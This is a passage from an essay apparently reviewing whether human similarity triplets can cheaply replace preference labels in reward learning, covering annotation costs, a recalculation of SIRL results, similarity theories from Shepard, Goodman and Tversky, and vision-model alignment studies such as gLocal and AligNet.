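Preference labels are also less consistent when the choice is harder. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one response only slightly better chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). The researchers therefore tested reward models only on the strong preferences. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged 400 pairs of responses from dementia-care dialogues. Their kappa was 0.52, about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

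The most informative questions may be the hardest to answer. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), an algorithm chose the pairs of robot behaviors on which several reward models disagreed most, but the two behaviors often looked identical to people. The researchers added a "skip" button and included more pairs chosen at random. In *DAPPER* (2025), people said they couldn't distinguish about 60% of the most similar pairs. When they could tell the behaviors apart, they chose the one closer to an assigned target more than 80% of the time.

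### What an answer costs in time

Participants in the study by Muttenthaler and colleagues answered 330 triplets in about 45 minutes, for £7.70 plus a £0.77 bonus. That comes to eight seconds and 2.6 pence per answer, including instructions and breaks. At that rate, 1,000 triplets would take about two and a quarter hours and cost £26.

Robot paths take longer to judge because people have to watch them move. In the study by Dennler and colleagues, picking a favorite from three robot signals took 27 seconds. Long texts take even longer. For *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answered questions by browsing the web, annotators had to read the question, an answer and its references, and rate how trustworthy those references were before they gave a preference.

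The price of a usable answer should include the answers a project throws away. The action-video researchers kept 62.2% of their raw triplets after removing careless responses, so each usable answer cost 1.6 times the nominal price. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept 84% of its preference judgments, so each usable one cost about 1.2 times the nominal price. The difference may come from recruitment and filtering rather than from the questions.

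If people spend most of their time watching the paths, a triplet should take about 1.5 times as long as a label, because it shows three paths instead of two. It could take up to three times as long if people compare every pair separately. For items people can take in at a glance, the difference may be small. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues asked people to pick the most positive word from a list and label it, each extra word added only 0.63 seconds to a base time of about four seconds.

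Their results also show why a project should count seconds as well as answers. They simulated annotators from real ratings of words and measured how many answers a model needed to reach 75% accuracy in classifying words as positive or negative. Multiplying these by response times from a separate experiment with real people gives the total time:

| Question | Answers needed | Seconds per answer | Total time |
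|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most extreme of four words and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking reduces the number of answers by 85% but the time by only 42%, and it takes slightly longer overall than picking one word. Counting answers can therefore misrepresent the time saved. The same caution applies to any comparison that counts a triplet and a label as equal, although these tasks did not ask about similarity.

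A better screen design can lower the cost of each triplet. Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014) report in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons* that simple changes to the display produced much better maps. For instance, someone could see path A with eight others and pick the two most like it. Each of those two is then closer to A than each of the remaining six, which gives 12 triplets from one screen. Because these triplets overlap, they give less information than 12 separate answers. Preference questions can also give several labels per screen, since picking a favorite from eight paths gives seven.

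Boredom may make long sessions harder for people. Jamieson and Nowak describe triplets as natural and easy to answer, but they cite research in which people found them extremely tedious, which they suggest could lead to mistakes. Bobu and colleagues say that both similarity and preference questions become harder when several important features change at once.

### When shared triplets pay for themselves

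A project can use the preference label as its unit of price. Buying triplets saves money when

price of a triplet × number of shared triplets < labels saved per person × number of people

The labels saved are the difference between how many a person would need without the triplets and how many they need with them, for the same accuracy. One person with several tasks counts once for each task that needs its own reward model. With 1,000 triplets at 1.5 times the price of a label, the left side is 1,500, so the break-even points are:

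| People or tasks | Labels that each must save |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 150 |
| 20 | 75 |
| 100 | 15 |

Similarity triplets can save each person at most the number of preference labels they would otherwise have given. RAPL learned each real robot task from 20 rankings, or 60 pairwise labels. Even if triplets could replace all of those labels, which they can't, 1,000 triplets would have to be reused across at least 25 people or tasks to break even. Merker and colleagues used ten questions per task, which would raise that minimum to 150, although their method also starts with demonstrations and a list of candidate features.

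Errors change the result only if they affect the two kinds of answer differently. If they double both the triplets and the labels that a project needs, both sides of the rule double. By the rough figures above, a project needs 4.8 times as many triplets as it would without errors, and 3.6 times as many labels if the label error rate is 20%. The saving per person, measured in error-free labels, would then have to be about a third larger than the table shows.

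### Recalculating the SIRL results

In the SIRL simulations, the random network was often the strongest rival, but it received no extra data to match SIRL's 1,000 triplets. If a triplet costs as much as a label, the money for those triplets would have bought 50 extra labels for each of the 20 rewards that Bobu and colleagues tested. If a triplet costs 1.5 times as much as a label, the money would have bought 75 extra labels for each reward.

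The published graphs plot accuracy against labels per reward, so reading them at equal cost means comparing SIRL with the random network farther to the right:

| Labels per reward for SIRL | Labels for the random network, equal prices | Labels for the random network, triplets at 1.5 times the price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 85 |
| 50 | 100 | 125 |
| 100 | 150 | 175 |
| 140 | 190 | 215 |

The correction matters most at the left of the graphs, where SIRL seems to need very few labels. With 10 labels for each of 20 rewards, SIRL used 1,200 answers in total and the random network used 200. The graphs stop at 190 labels per reward, so we can't use them to compare the two at equal cost when SIRL has more than 140 labels per reward, or more than 115 at the higher price.

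The number of triplets also matters. In GridRobot, 100 triplets were enough, and the same effort would have produced only five extra labels per reward, or 7.5 at the higher estimate of effort per triplet. SIRL's lead there is therefore good evidence that triplets can be worth collecting. JacoRobot needed more triplets, and the effort spent on the 500 in the middle test would have produced 25 to 38 extra labels per reward. Comparing SIRL with the random network at the same number of labels leaves out that effort, so it overstates SIRL's advantage in JacoRobot, the more realistic environment.

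The comparison with networks pretrained on preferences needs no such correction. If a triplet answer and a preference answer cost the same, SIRL still outperforms those networks with 1,000 answers. This shows that triplets were a better way to pretrain the network than those uses of preference labels, but not that pretraining was worth its cost.

The result also depends on the choice of 20 rewards. Replacing the 1,000 triplets with preference labels would have added 200 labels per reward if there were five rewards, but only 10 if there were 100.

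In the study with real people, the triplets cost as much as 100 extra labels per participant, or 150 at the higher price. A model using labels alone at the same cost would have trained on 170 or 220 labels per participant instead of 70, but each participant gave only 100, so the data can't be used for that comparison. If the same 1,000 triplets worked for 100 people, they would have to save only 10 to 15 labels per person to cover their cost.

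The number of labels saved also depends on how accurate the robot has to be. If SIRL's frozen representation contains the right features, it may reach an accuracy that ordinary learning needs hundreds of labels to match. If a feature is missing, ordinary learning will be more accurate once it has enough labels.

All these calculations use accuracy on paths from the same collection as the training data. For someone paying for labels who cares about accuracy after the laptop moves, the number of labels saved on the moved-laptop test is a better measure.

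## Whether similarity judgments capture what people value

Triplets reduce the need for preference labels only if the differences people notice are also the ones they care about. The similarity-first plan assumes that if two paths look alike to the mug's owner, the owner will value them about equally. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued about what similarity judgments measure, mostly using countries, faces and animals rather than robots.

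### Shepard's law of generalization

The psychologist Roger Shepard gave a good reason to expect a link between similarity and value. His universal law of generalization, published in 1987, is about someone who knows that one item has a certain consequence, such as tasting good, and has to guess whether another item has it too. Their expectation falls exponentially with the distance between the items:

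g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here d is the distance on a map of how people perceive the items, and k sets how quickly the expectation falls. Shepard and Kannappan explain where the curve comes from in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. The person assumes that the known item lies in a "consequential" region of the map, where everything has the same consequence, but doesn't know the region's location, size or shape.

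For example, a diner who is new to a cuisine enjoys a noodle dish and wonders about spicier ones. If the range they enjoy is s steps wide and could equally well lie anywhere around the first dish, the chance that it includes a dish d steps spicier is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. The diner thinks the range could be one, two or four steps wide, with equal probability:

| Steps spicier | Range 1 wide | Range 2 wide | Range 4 wide | Average | Formula with k = 0.87 |
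|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

None of the three ranges gives an exponential curve, but their average nearly does.

Shepard also argued from evolution that an object important to survival always belongs to a class of similar objects (quoted in *Concept Formation*). Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) note in *Respects for Similarity* that it makes sense to be careful around an unfamiliar snake if it looks more like a rattlesnake than a garter snake. They suggest that perception evolved so that similarity roughly tracks what matters to people.

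This supports the similarity-first plan, but only for people who don't yet know what the consequence depends on. A diner with a peanut allergy knows that a dish containing peanuts is dangerous, even if it resembles a safe dish in every other way. Preference learning often involves people like this diner, who already know what they want and need the robot to learn it.

### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that similarity explained very little, and in a 1972 essay he called it "a pretender, an imposter, a quack" (Goodman, 2020, French translation).

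Goodman first considers the idea that two things are similar if they share many properties. If any group of things counts as a property, then in a world of n things, every pair shares 2^(n−2) properties. On a menu of ten dishes, noodles with peanuts share 256 properties with noodles without peanuts, and just as many with chocolate cake. We could count only the important properties, but importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may notice a suitcase's shape and color, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about its destination.

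Naming the property being compared removes the ambiguity in a similarity judgment, but it also makes the notion of similarity redundant. Saying that two dishes are similar in containing peanuts just means that both contain peanuts.

Another of Goodman's examples shows that comparing items in pairs can miss whether they all share a feature. One disc is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Each pair shares one color, but no color appears on all three. In a second set, each pair also shares exactly one color, but all three discs are half red, with blue, yellow and green as their other halves. Someone who judges similarity by the number of shared colors would find every pair equally similar in both sets. Those judgments wouldn't reveal that a person who wants red would accept all three discs in the second set but only two of Goodman's.

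People's answers to triplets of THINGS photographs agreed far more often than they would if people answered almost at random, as we would expect if similarity were as empty as Goodman suggests. Medin and colleagues accept that people agree fairly well, but describe a possible "hidden contract" in which experimenters and participants find the same features obvious, and experimenters study only situations where those features matter. The SIRL experimenters went further by explaining the relevant features in advance.

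### Tversky's contrast model

The psychologist Amos Tversky doubted that distances on a map were the right way to describe similarity. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated each item as a set of features instead. In this contrast model, the similarity of item a to item b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A and B) − α f(A only) − β f(B only)

The function f adds up how noticeable the features are. The weight θ sets how much shared features increase the similarity, while α and β set how much the features unique to each item reduce it.

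Unlike a distance, this score can depend on the order of the items. Suppose two countries share features worth 5, while the better-known country has other features worth 6 and the lesser-known one has other features worth 2. Let θ be 1, α be 0.8 and β be 0.2, with α larger than β because people focus on the country they are asked about. The similarity of the lesser-known country to the better-known one is then 5 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 2.2. In the other direction, it is 5 − 4.8 − 0.4 = −0.2.

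Tversky found this kind of asymmetry. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Across 21 pairs of countries, other students also gave higher similarity ratings when the better-known country came second. But in *Asymmetries of Comparison* (Aguilar and Medin, 1999), 84 students' ratings of countries and animals showed no such difference. Aguilar and Medin eventually found the asymmetry when each person rated pairs in both directions, and concluded that it appears only in limited circumstances. A triplet question has no direction, so asymmetry is a minor problem for the similarity-first plan.

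The wording of the question may matter more. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group which was more different. Most people in both groups chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, with 67% calling them more similar and 70% calling them more different. Tversky argued that people give more weight to shared features when judging similarity than when judging difference. Asking for the odd one out might therefore draw more attention to peanuts than asking which two dishes are most alike, even though the two questions are logically equivalent. This is a guess, because Tversky tested pairs of countries rather than triplets.

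### Whether the other items change the answer

The triplet loss assumes that two items are equally far apart whatever the third one is. Tversky tested a similar assumption by asking people which of three countries was most like Austria, changing only one of the options:

| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary and Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary and Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

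Tversky thought that the third country changed which features people noticed. With Poland on the list, the countries divide naturally by political system, and Austria goes with democratic Sweden. With Norway instead, they divide by geography, and Austria goes with its neighbor Hungary.

But Norway may have taken votes from Sweden, and Poland from Hungary. If all of Norway's votes would otherwise have gone to Sweden, and all of Poland's to Hungary, then Sweden's support against Hungary fell only from 49% to 40%. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's Diagnosticity Principle*, checked for this by also asking people to rank all three options, so that a new option couldn't split the vote. They ran four preregistered studies with Dutch students and American online workers, using either faces or countries. When people chose one option, the effect was real but smaller than Tversky's,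 at 0.23 standard deviations. In the rankings it was 0.09, not significantly different from zero. One of the four studies still found a clear effect in the rankings, so the matter isn't settled, but treating distances as fixed, as the triplet loss does, may not be far wrong.

The choice of items can still influence the answers. People rated neighboring countries as more similar when the list mixed European pairs with American pairs than when every pair came from one continent. Tversky's explanation is that being European doesn't distinguish the countries on a list where all of them are European. Similarly, if no dish in the collection contains peanuts, a robot can't learn about peanuts from the triplets. Whoever selects the items therefore has some control over which features the robot learns.

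### How comparison fixes the respects

Medin and colleagues agree with Goodman that similarity depends on the respects in which people compare things, but they argue that the comparison itself determines these respects in an orderly way. They showed 24 students pairs of pictures and asked for similarities and differences. One figure could have three or four prongs, depending on how people saw a bump at its end. People tended to describe it as having the same number of prongs as the figure beside it, which clearly had either three or four. On average, an ambiguous picture received 15.75 descriptions that fitted the picture it was paired with and 4.86 that didn't.

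Stating a purpose also changes the respects in which people compare things. Medin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a raccoon and a snake to be much more similar when they thought of them as pets. Knowledge also affects the comparison. Beginners sort physics problems by surface details, while experts sort them by the underlying principle. Similarly, a diner with a peanut allergy knows to compare dishes by whether they contain peanuts.

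Medin and colleagues also explain why a general judgment of similarity can be more useful than a judgment about one property. If two things are alike in many ways, facts about one will probably be true of the other, including facts nobody has thought to check. The similarity-first plan depends on this inference because its designers don't know which features future users will care about.

People judge similarity consistently enough for a model to learn the pattern within one domain, but that pattern may not generalize to others. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, collected 428,400 similarity ratings from over 1,200 people for photographs in six domains, including animals, fruits and furniture. For each domain, they learned how much weight to give each number a pretrained vision model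 uses to represent a photograph. The weighted numbers explained nearly twice as much of the variation in the ratings as the unweighted numbers did, but weights learned from fruits didn't work for animals.

A consistent pattern also doesn't have to follow people's values. The students had nothing to gain or lose from the number of prongs, and the experimenters didn't ask them what they wanted.

### The peanut example

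Diners might be asked to pair the two most similar of three noodle dishes: a plain one, the same dish with peanuts, and a peanut-free version that is one step spicier. Most would pair the plain dish with the peanut dish because they seem nearly identical. A diner with a severe peanut allergy would pair the plain dish with the spicier one because both are safe to eat.

The robot's representation has two numbers. One is spiciness, and the other is s if the dish contains peanuts and 0 if it doesn't. The squared distance is s² between the plain and peanut dishes, 1 between the plain and spicy dishes, and 1 + s² between the peanut and spicy dishes. With a margin of 1, the triplet loss for the majority's answer is s². For the allergic diner's answer it is 3 − 2s², as long as s is at most 1. If one diner in five has the allergy, the average penalty is:

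| Size of s | Majority's answer | Allergic diner's answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.98 | 0.604 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.600 |

If the scale of spiciness stays fixed, training on this triplet shrinks s toward zero, even if almost a third of the diners have the allergy. The assumption behind SIRL, that people notice every relevant difference, holds here, since everyone can see the peanuts. But the difference looks small to most people, so it becomes small in the representation too.

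Suppose training stops when s is 0.1, and the designer freezes the representation, as in SIRL. The robot then learns the allergic diner's reward from labels that compare the plain dish with the peanut dish. The diner always picks the plain one. Designers usually penalize large weights in a reward model so that it doesn't rely too heavily on accidental patterns in a few labels. If the penalty is 0.05 times the squared weight, the number of labels needed is

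n = 0.1 × ln( p / (1 − p) ) / ( s² × (1 − p) )

where p is how confident the model has to be that the diner will choose the plain dish.

| Confidence needed | Labels if s = 1 | Labels if s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 220 |
| 95% | 6 | 589 |
| 99% | 46 | 4,596 |

Shrinking the feature by a factor of 10 multiplies the number of labels needed by about 100, however strong the penalty is. For an allergy, 90% isn't enough, because it corresponds to a score difference of 2.2, and a peanut dish that the diner would otherwise like better by 3 would still score higher.

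These figures also assume that every label is about peanuts. If a tenth of the dishes contain peanuts and the robot chooses pairs at random, only 18% of the pairs will have peanuts in exactly one dish. The robot would then need about 1,220 labels instead of 220.

If the designer dropped the penalty, a few labels would be enough to give the peanut number a large weight, but that weight would also magnify any errors in the representation. Suppose the network's estimate of the peanut number is typically off by 0.1, the same as the difference between a dish with peanuts and one without. If the errors follow a bell curve and half the dishes contain peanuts, even the best cutoff would misclassify 31% of the dishes. And if s has shrunk to zero, no number of preference labels will help until the designer unfreezes the representation.

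Preference labels would miss the peanuts too if nobody in the original group cared about them, as with the spill-proof laptops.

The example is invented, but a milder version of the problem appeared in the color preferences that Canal and colleagues studied, where people weighed the features differently in forming preferences than in perceiving colors. Some SIRL participants' trouble with trade-offs may be another sign of it. Neither result shows how often a small visible difference is decisive.

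### Naming the respect

One remedy is to specify in the question how to compare the items, as in "Which two dishes are most alike in whether they contain peanuts?" Everyone would then pair the two peanut-free dishes. Aguilar and Medin found no asymmetries when they asked people to compare countries with respect to size.

But Goodman's objection applies here. For a menu of 100 dishes, the designer could learn which ones contain peanuts by asking 100 yes-or-no questions, without any triplets. Those answers would also not cover spiciness or texture. Asking about peanuts therefore gives up the main attraction of the similarity-first plan, which is a task-neutral representation that should work for wishes nobody has mentioned yet.

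Asking about similarity for a named purpose keeps more of this neutrality. For example, a designer could ask which two dishes are most alike as meals for guests with allergies, and people could then consider peanuts, shellfish and anything else that seems relevant. Jeong and colleagues took a comparable approach by teaching their robot a separate notion of similarity for each purpose. However, each purpose needs its own triplets, so each set of triplets serves fewer tasks.

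### Triplets that isolate one feature

A designer can also leave the question open and choose the dishes more carefully. Suppose people see two identical plain dishes and one with peanuts. Nobody would group the peanut dish with one of the plain ones, even if they think the difference is trivial. The triplet loss is then 2 × (1 − s²), which falls to zero as s rises to 1.

The robot needs many such triplets. If a fraction q of the triplets isolate peanuts and the rest are like the majority's answer above, the average penalty is 2q + s² × (1 − 3q). Training increases s only if q is more than a third, so adding a few peanut-isolating triplets to a large random collection would have little effect.

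This method doesn't require annotators to name the feature, but the designer has to think of it. It also makes every isolated feature look important: triplets that isolate the color of the plate would enlarge that feature just as effectively, because people can see the color whether or not they care about it. The designer's list of features then determines what the robot represents, which is the handcrafting that similarity judgments were supposed to avoid. If the designer already suspects that peanuts matter, a preference question about the same two dishes would also reveal which one the diner wants.

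### A separate map for each person

The allergic diner's answers disappear partly because the robot combines them with everyone else's. Averaging ratings has the same effect. If nine people rate the similarity of the plain and peanut dishes 10 out of 10 and the allergic diner rates it 0, the average is still 9. A robot could avoid this by fitting a separate map to each person.

Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, tested how much this helps with photographs. Eight people each had 45 minutes to arrange the same 100 images inside a circle, with similar images close together. DreamSim, a model trained to predict how people in general judge image similarity, describes each image with 1,792 numbers. The researchers learned a separate set of weights on these numbers for each person. They fitted the weights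 on 80 images and tested them on the other 20, over many different splits.

The general model's similarities had an average correlation of 0.245 with a person's own arrangement, compared with 0.314 for the personal models. This improvement was modest, but it occurred for all eight people. People who arranged the images alike also tended to get similar personal models (a correlation of 0.77 across pairs of people), which suggests that the models captured real differences between them. Chong and colleagues didn't ask what anyone preferred, so their study can't show whether a personal model would make preferences easier to learn.

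Personal weights also may not restore a feature that the general model has nearly lost. Chong and colleagues penalized each weight by the square of its distance from 1. Restoring a peanut number that had shrunk to a tenth of its size would take a weight of 10, which carries 81 times the penalty of a weight of 2. The weights can't restore a feature that the model doesn't compute at all.

If each person has a separate map, people can also no longer share triplets. At 45 minutes each, ten people would spend seven and a half hours on their maps before giving any preference labels. Each person could still use their map for many tasks, but it may suit some tasks better than others. If the allergic diner judges similarity by what is safe to eat, their map will mainly reflect whether foods contain peanuts. That is useful when the robot cooks for them, but it could be less helpful when they ask it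 to plan a meal for friends without allergies.

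## Whether human-like representations generalize better in vision

A representation of how people in general see things may leave out a detail like the peanuts, but it could still help a machine handle new cases. The largest tests of that idea come from computer vision. They measure whether a model recognizes what a photograph shows, not whether it does what somebody wants, so they bear on preferences only by analogy.

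The closest analogy is few-shot learning, where a model that already has a representation learns new categories from a few labeled examples of each. The robot faces a similar task when the owner's sister moves in and gives it a few preference labels. Vision researchers also evaluate models out of distribution, for example by training them on photographs and testing them on sketches. Much of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 labeled categories.

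### Comparing 491 existing models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how well 491 vision models, all trained on ImageNet, agreed with the more than 425,000 human similarity ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected. For the few-shot test, they trained a simple classifier on each model's representations to recognize the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, using 1 to 80 examples per category.

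They expected a U-shaped result. In their formula for how disagreement wastes answers, a student who disagrees with the teacher on 90% of triplets does no worse than one who disagrees on 10%, because the first student can reverse every answer. Learning should be slowest when the two agree half the time, since the teacher's answers then carry no information for the student.

The few-shot results did follow a U shape, and so did the results on three harder sets of images. ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that fool most ImageNet models, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and statues, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. The table compares the five models that agreed with people on the most triplets, the five closest to the average and the five that agreed on the fewest:

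| Accuracy | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 44.6% | 18.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 54.3% | 41.8% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.3% | 29.9% | 37.0% |

These large gaps may partly reflect that some models are better than others overall. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths controlled for accuracy on ImageNet, the correlation between accuracy on the harder images and a model's distance from average alignment was between 0.11 and 0.24, which accounts for at most about 6% of the variation. Alignment predicted one-shot learning better, accounting for about 20% of the variation. The relationship was weaker for grayscale pictures of clothes and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs that people had rated.

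The left arm of the U could also reflect differences between model families. In the theory, the bottom of the curve is at 50% agreement, but the test placed it at the average alignment of the models tested. Every model in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, which may have more to do with their training than with reversed triplets. In the ResNet family, adding layers raised alignment without improving few-shot learning, while in a related family it did the opposite.

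Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is often sufficient for good generalization but not necessary. They also warn that raising a model's alignment only to a moderate level could make the model worse, so a project that can't collect enough human judgments might do better to skip alignment. Both points assume that alignment causes the differences in generalization, but comparing already trained models can't establish that.

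In the same study, agreement on triplets was almost perfectly correlated (0.992) with agreement on the rank order of similarity ratings, so triplets lose very little of that order. But a measure that also used the size of the ratings tended to predict performance best, so asking people to rate similarity on a scale seems to give some useful information that triplets leave out.

### Realigning a model with human triplets

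A stronger test is to change a model's alignment and measure the effect on its performance. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, using the 4.70 million THINGS triplets, in which 12,340 people judged photographs of 1,854 objects. Each triplet showed three randomly chosen objects, so people mostly grouped them by broad kind, such as animals or food.

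The main subjects of the experiment were CLIP models, which learn to match images with their captions. If S is the similarity between two images in the model's representation, the probability that a and b are the most alike of three images is

P(a and b) = e^S(a,b) / ( e^S(a,b) + e^S(a,c) + e^S(b,c) )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with three options instead of two. Training leaves the CLIP model itself alone and learns a linear transformation, which replaces each number in the representation with a weighted sum of all the numbers. The researchers compared two ways of learning it. The naive transform fits the human answers as well as possible, with only a penalty on large weights. The other, called gLocal, tries to change the global arrangement of images while keeping the local one:

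loss = (1 − α) × triplet loss + α × neighborhood loss + λ × distance from plain rescaling

The neighborhood loss grows as ImageNet photographs that were close together before the transformation move apart. The last term discourages the transformation from doing much more than scaling the whole representation. An α of 0.1 worked best, which put most of the weight on the human answers.

These are the results for one of the larger CLIP models. Five-shot accuracy is the average over six sets of images. Anomaly detection means spotting images that don't belong to a known category, and guessing would score 50%.

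| | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS triplets | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Five-shot accuracy | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |
| Photographs still close to their old nearest neighbor | – | 12.2% | 76.3% |

The two transforms aligned the model equally well with human similarity judgments, but their five-shot accuracies differed by 22 percentage points. Two other CLIP models showed the same pattern. In this model, the naive transform improved anomaly detection but severely impaired few-shot learning, so the same change in alignment can help with one task and hurt another.

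### Why an alignment score can't predict generalization

Some distances that Muttenthaler and colleagues report for this model explain the gap:

| Pair of objects | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry and scrambled egg | 0.303 | 0.005 | 0.401 |
| Otter and warthog | 0.305 | 0.006 | 0.382 |
| Cat and traffic light | 0.285 | 1.379 | 0.982 |

The original model rated a cat and a traffic light as more similar than curry and scrambled egg, which few people would do. Both transforms correct this, and both get full credit because a triplet answer depends only on which pair is closest.

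But the naive transform has also pushed curry and scrambled egg almost onto the same point, which leaves hardly any difference for a classifier that has to learn to tell them apart from five photographs of each. The same thing happened to the peanut number in the allergic diner example. Muttenthaler and colleagues looked at which photographs the naive transform placed together, and it seemed to have discarded pose, color, the number of objects and everything else except the kind of object.

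This kind of damage rarely lowers a model's score on the THINGS triplets, because each object appears in only one photograph and three random objects seldom differ only in a fine detail. An alignment score measures whether a model orders distances correctly in the comparisons people made. Few-shot learning also depends on distances that people weren't asked to compare, and on whether small differences are still large enough to use. A robot that agrees with its owner on every test triplet could fail in the same way.

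### Where gLocal helped

gLocal raised the same CLIP model's five-shot accuracy most on Entity-13, from 65.34% to 71.94%. Entity-13 is one of the four BREEDS benchmarks, in which the training and test images come from different subcategories. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from dalmatians and schnauzers and be tested on poodles. Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point on the finer categories of CIFAR-100 and on a set of textures. For two CLIP models trained on other collections of captioned images, accuracy on both of these datasets fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

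So the human answers helped most out of distribution, which is encouraging for the similarity-first plan. But the right answers in BREEDS are human groupings, so a model that has learned to group animals together will naturally do better on it. Learning how people sort objects may not help a model predict whether a mug's owner wants the robot to keep clear of the laptop, because that preference isn't a grouping of that kind.

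To check that the gains came from the content of people's answers, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the training with wrong answers. In each triplet, they replaced the object picked as the odd one out with one of the other two at random. CLIP models trained on these triplets did slightly worse than the originals and much worse than the gLocal versions. This rules out extra training alone, or the use of ImageNet photographs in the neighborhood loss, as the source of the gains. Other accurate information, such as category labels, might still have worked as well.

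The method failed on four older models trained on ImageNet labels instead of captions. One of them, ResNet-50, rose from 49.27% to 59.18% on Entity-13 but fell from 47.99% to 44.75% on CIFAR-100 and from 54.02% to 51.49% on textures. Anomaly detection got worse in almost every test of these models. The researchers suspect that the models never learned the concepts people use to organize objects. A linear transformation can only reweight and mix its inputs, so it can't add a missing concept.

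The benefit also depended on the classifier. With Tip-Adapter, a few-shot learning method for models like CLIP, gLocal made some models much better but made one worse on all six image datasets.

### AligNet

The human answers can also be used to change the whole network, so that it can learn concepts it lacks. But doing this directly with THINGS made models less accurate at one-shot learning on ImageNet in almost every setting that researchers tried. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) explains that powerful models quickly overfit to such a small set of photographs and forget many of their earlier skills.

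They and their colleagues got around this with AligNet, which they describe in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature* in November 2025. It has three steps:

1. **Teacher.** The researchers learn a linear transformation of a strong image and text model, SigLIP-So400m, from the THINGS answers. This raises its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, not far below the noise ceiling of 66.7%.
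2. **Synthetic triplets.** The teacher sorts the ImageNet photographs into clusters. The researchers then draw 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher answers them in place of people.
3. **Distillation.** Other models, the students, learn to reproduce the teacher's answers. A penalty keeps their weights near the starting values so that they don't forget what they already know.

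The teacher's answers are probabilities, not single choices. Lampinen and Greff give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely on superficial features such as the background. Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.80 that the fox and the cat are the most alike, 0.15 for the fox and the starfish, and 0.05 for the cat and the starfish. The student's penalty is the sum, over the three pairs, of

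teacher's probability × ln( teacher's probability / student's probability )

A student that assigns each pair a probability of one third gets a penalty of 0.49. One that swaps the first two probabilities, and so picks the cat, gets 1.09. The penalty is zero only if the student matches all three probabilities, so the student also learns how close the choice was.

### What AligNet changed

The researchers tested the students on Levels, their set of triplets at several levels of difficulty, which 473 people had answered. When all three photographs came from different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people on 36% to 57% of triplets, and after AligNet they agreed on 66% to 69%. One person matched the majority of the others on 62%. A model can exceed that rate because it can learn the typical answer, while individuals have their own quirks.

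The students' uncertainty also became higher on the same triplets that people were unsure about. For photographs from three different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from close to zero in most of the original models to about 0.5 after AligNet. A robot with this ability would be better at choosing when to ask its owner a question.

Performance on other tasks improved too:

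- **One-shot learning.** Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten sets of images. In the best case, identifying breeds of pets, it was 2.7 times as high.
- **New subcategories.** Every model improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks.
- **Misleading photographs.** Every model improved on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

However, AligNet made the ordinary SigLIP models slightly worse on corrupted images and artistic renditions. For SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, it usually improved few-shot learning but made little difference or reduced performance on several out-of-distribution versions of ImageNet.

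### How much of the gain came from people

AligNet's students learn from a teacher that was already a very good vision model before it was trained on human similarity answers. To separate the two influences, the researchers also ran steps 2 and 3 with the original teacher, skipping the THINGS training. The supplement to *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports that this version produced most of the one-shot improvement, and that adding the human answers gave a small but consistent further gain (p < 0.01). The 32 successes out of 40 are therefore mainly evidence that a weaker model can learn from a stronger one.

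People's answers may have mattered more on BREEDS. The teacher improved there after training on its own synthetic triplets, and some students overtook it on one of the benchmarks. Copying a better model doesn't easily explain either result, and the researchers call both suggestive evidence for the human contribution.

However, BREEDS takes its images from ImageNet, which also supplied the photographs for the synthetic triplets. In the dog example, the student would already have been fine-tuned on poodles and the teacher's similarity judgments about them. Poodles would be new only to the classifier on top. This is an easier test than showing the robot a laptop in a place it has never been.

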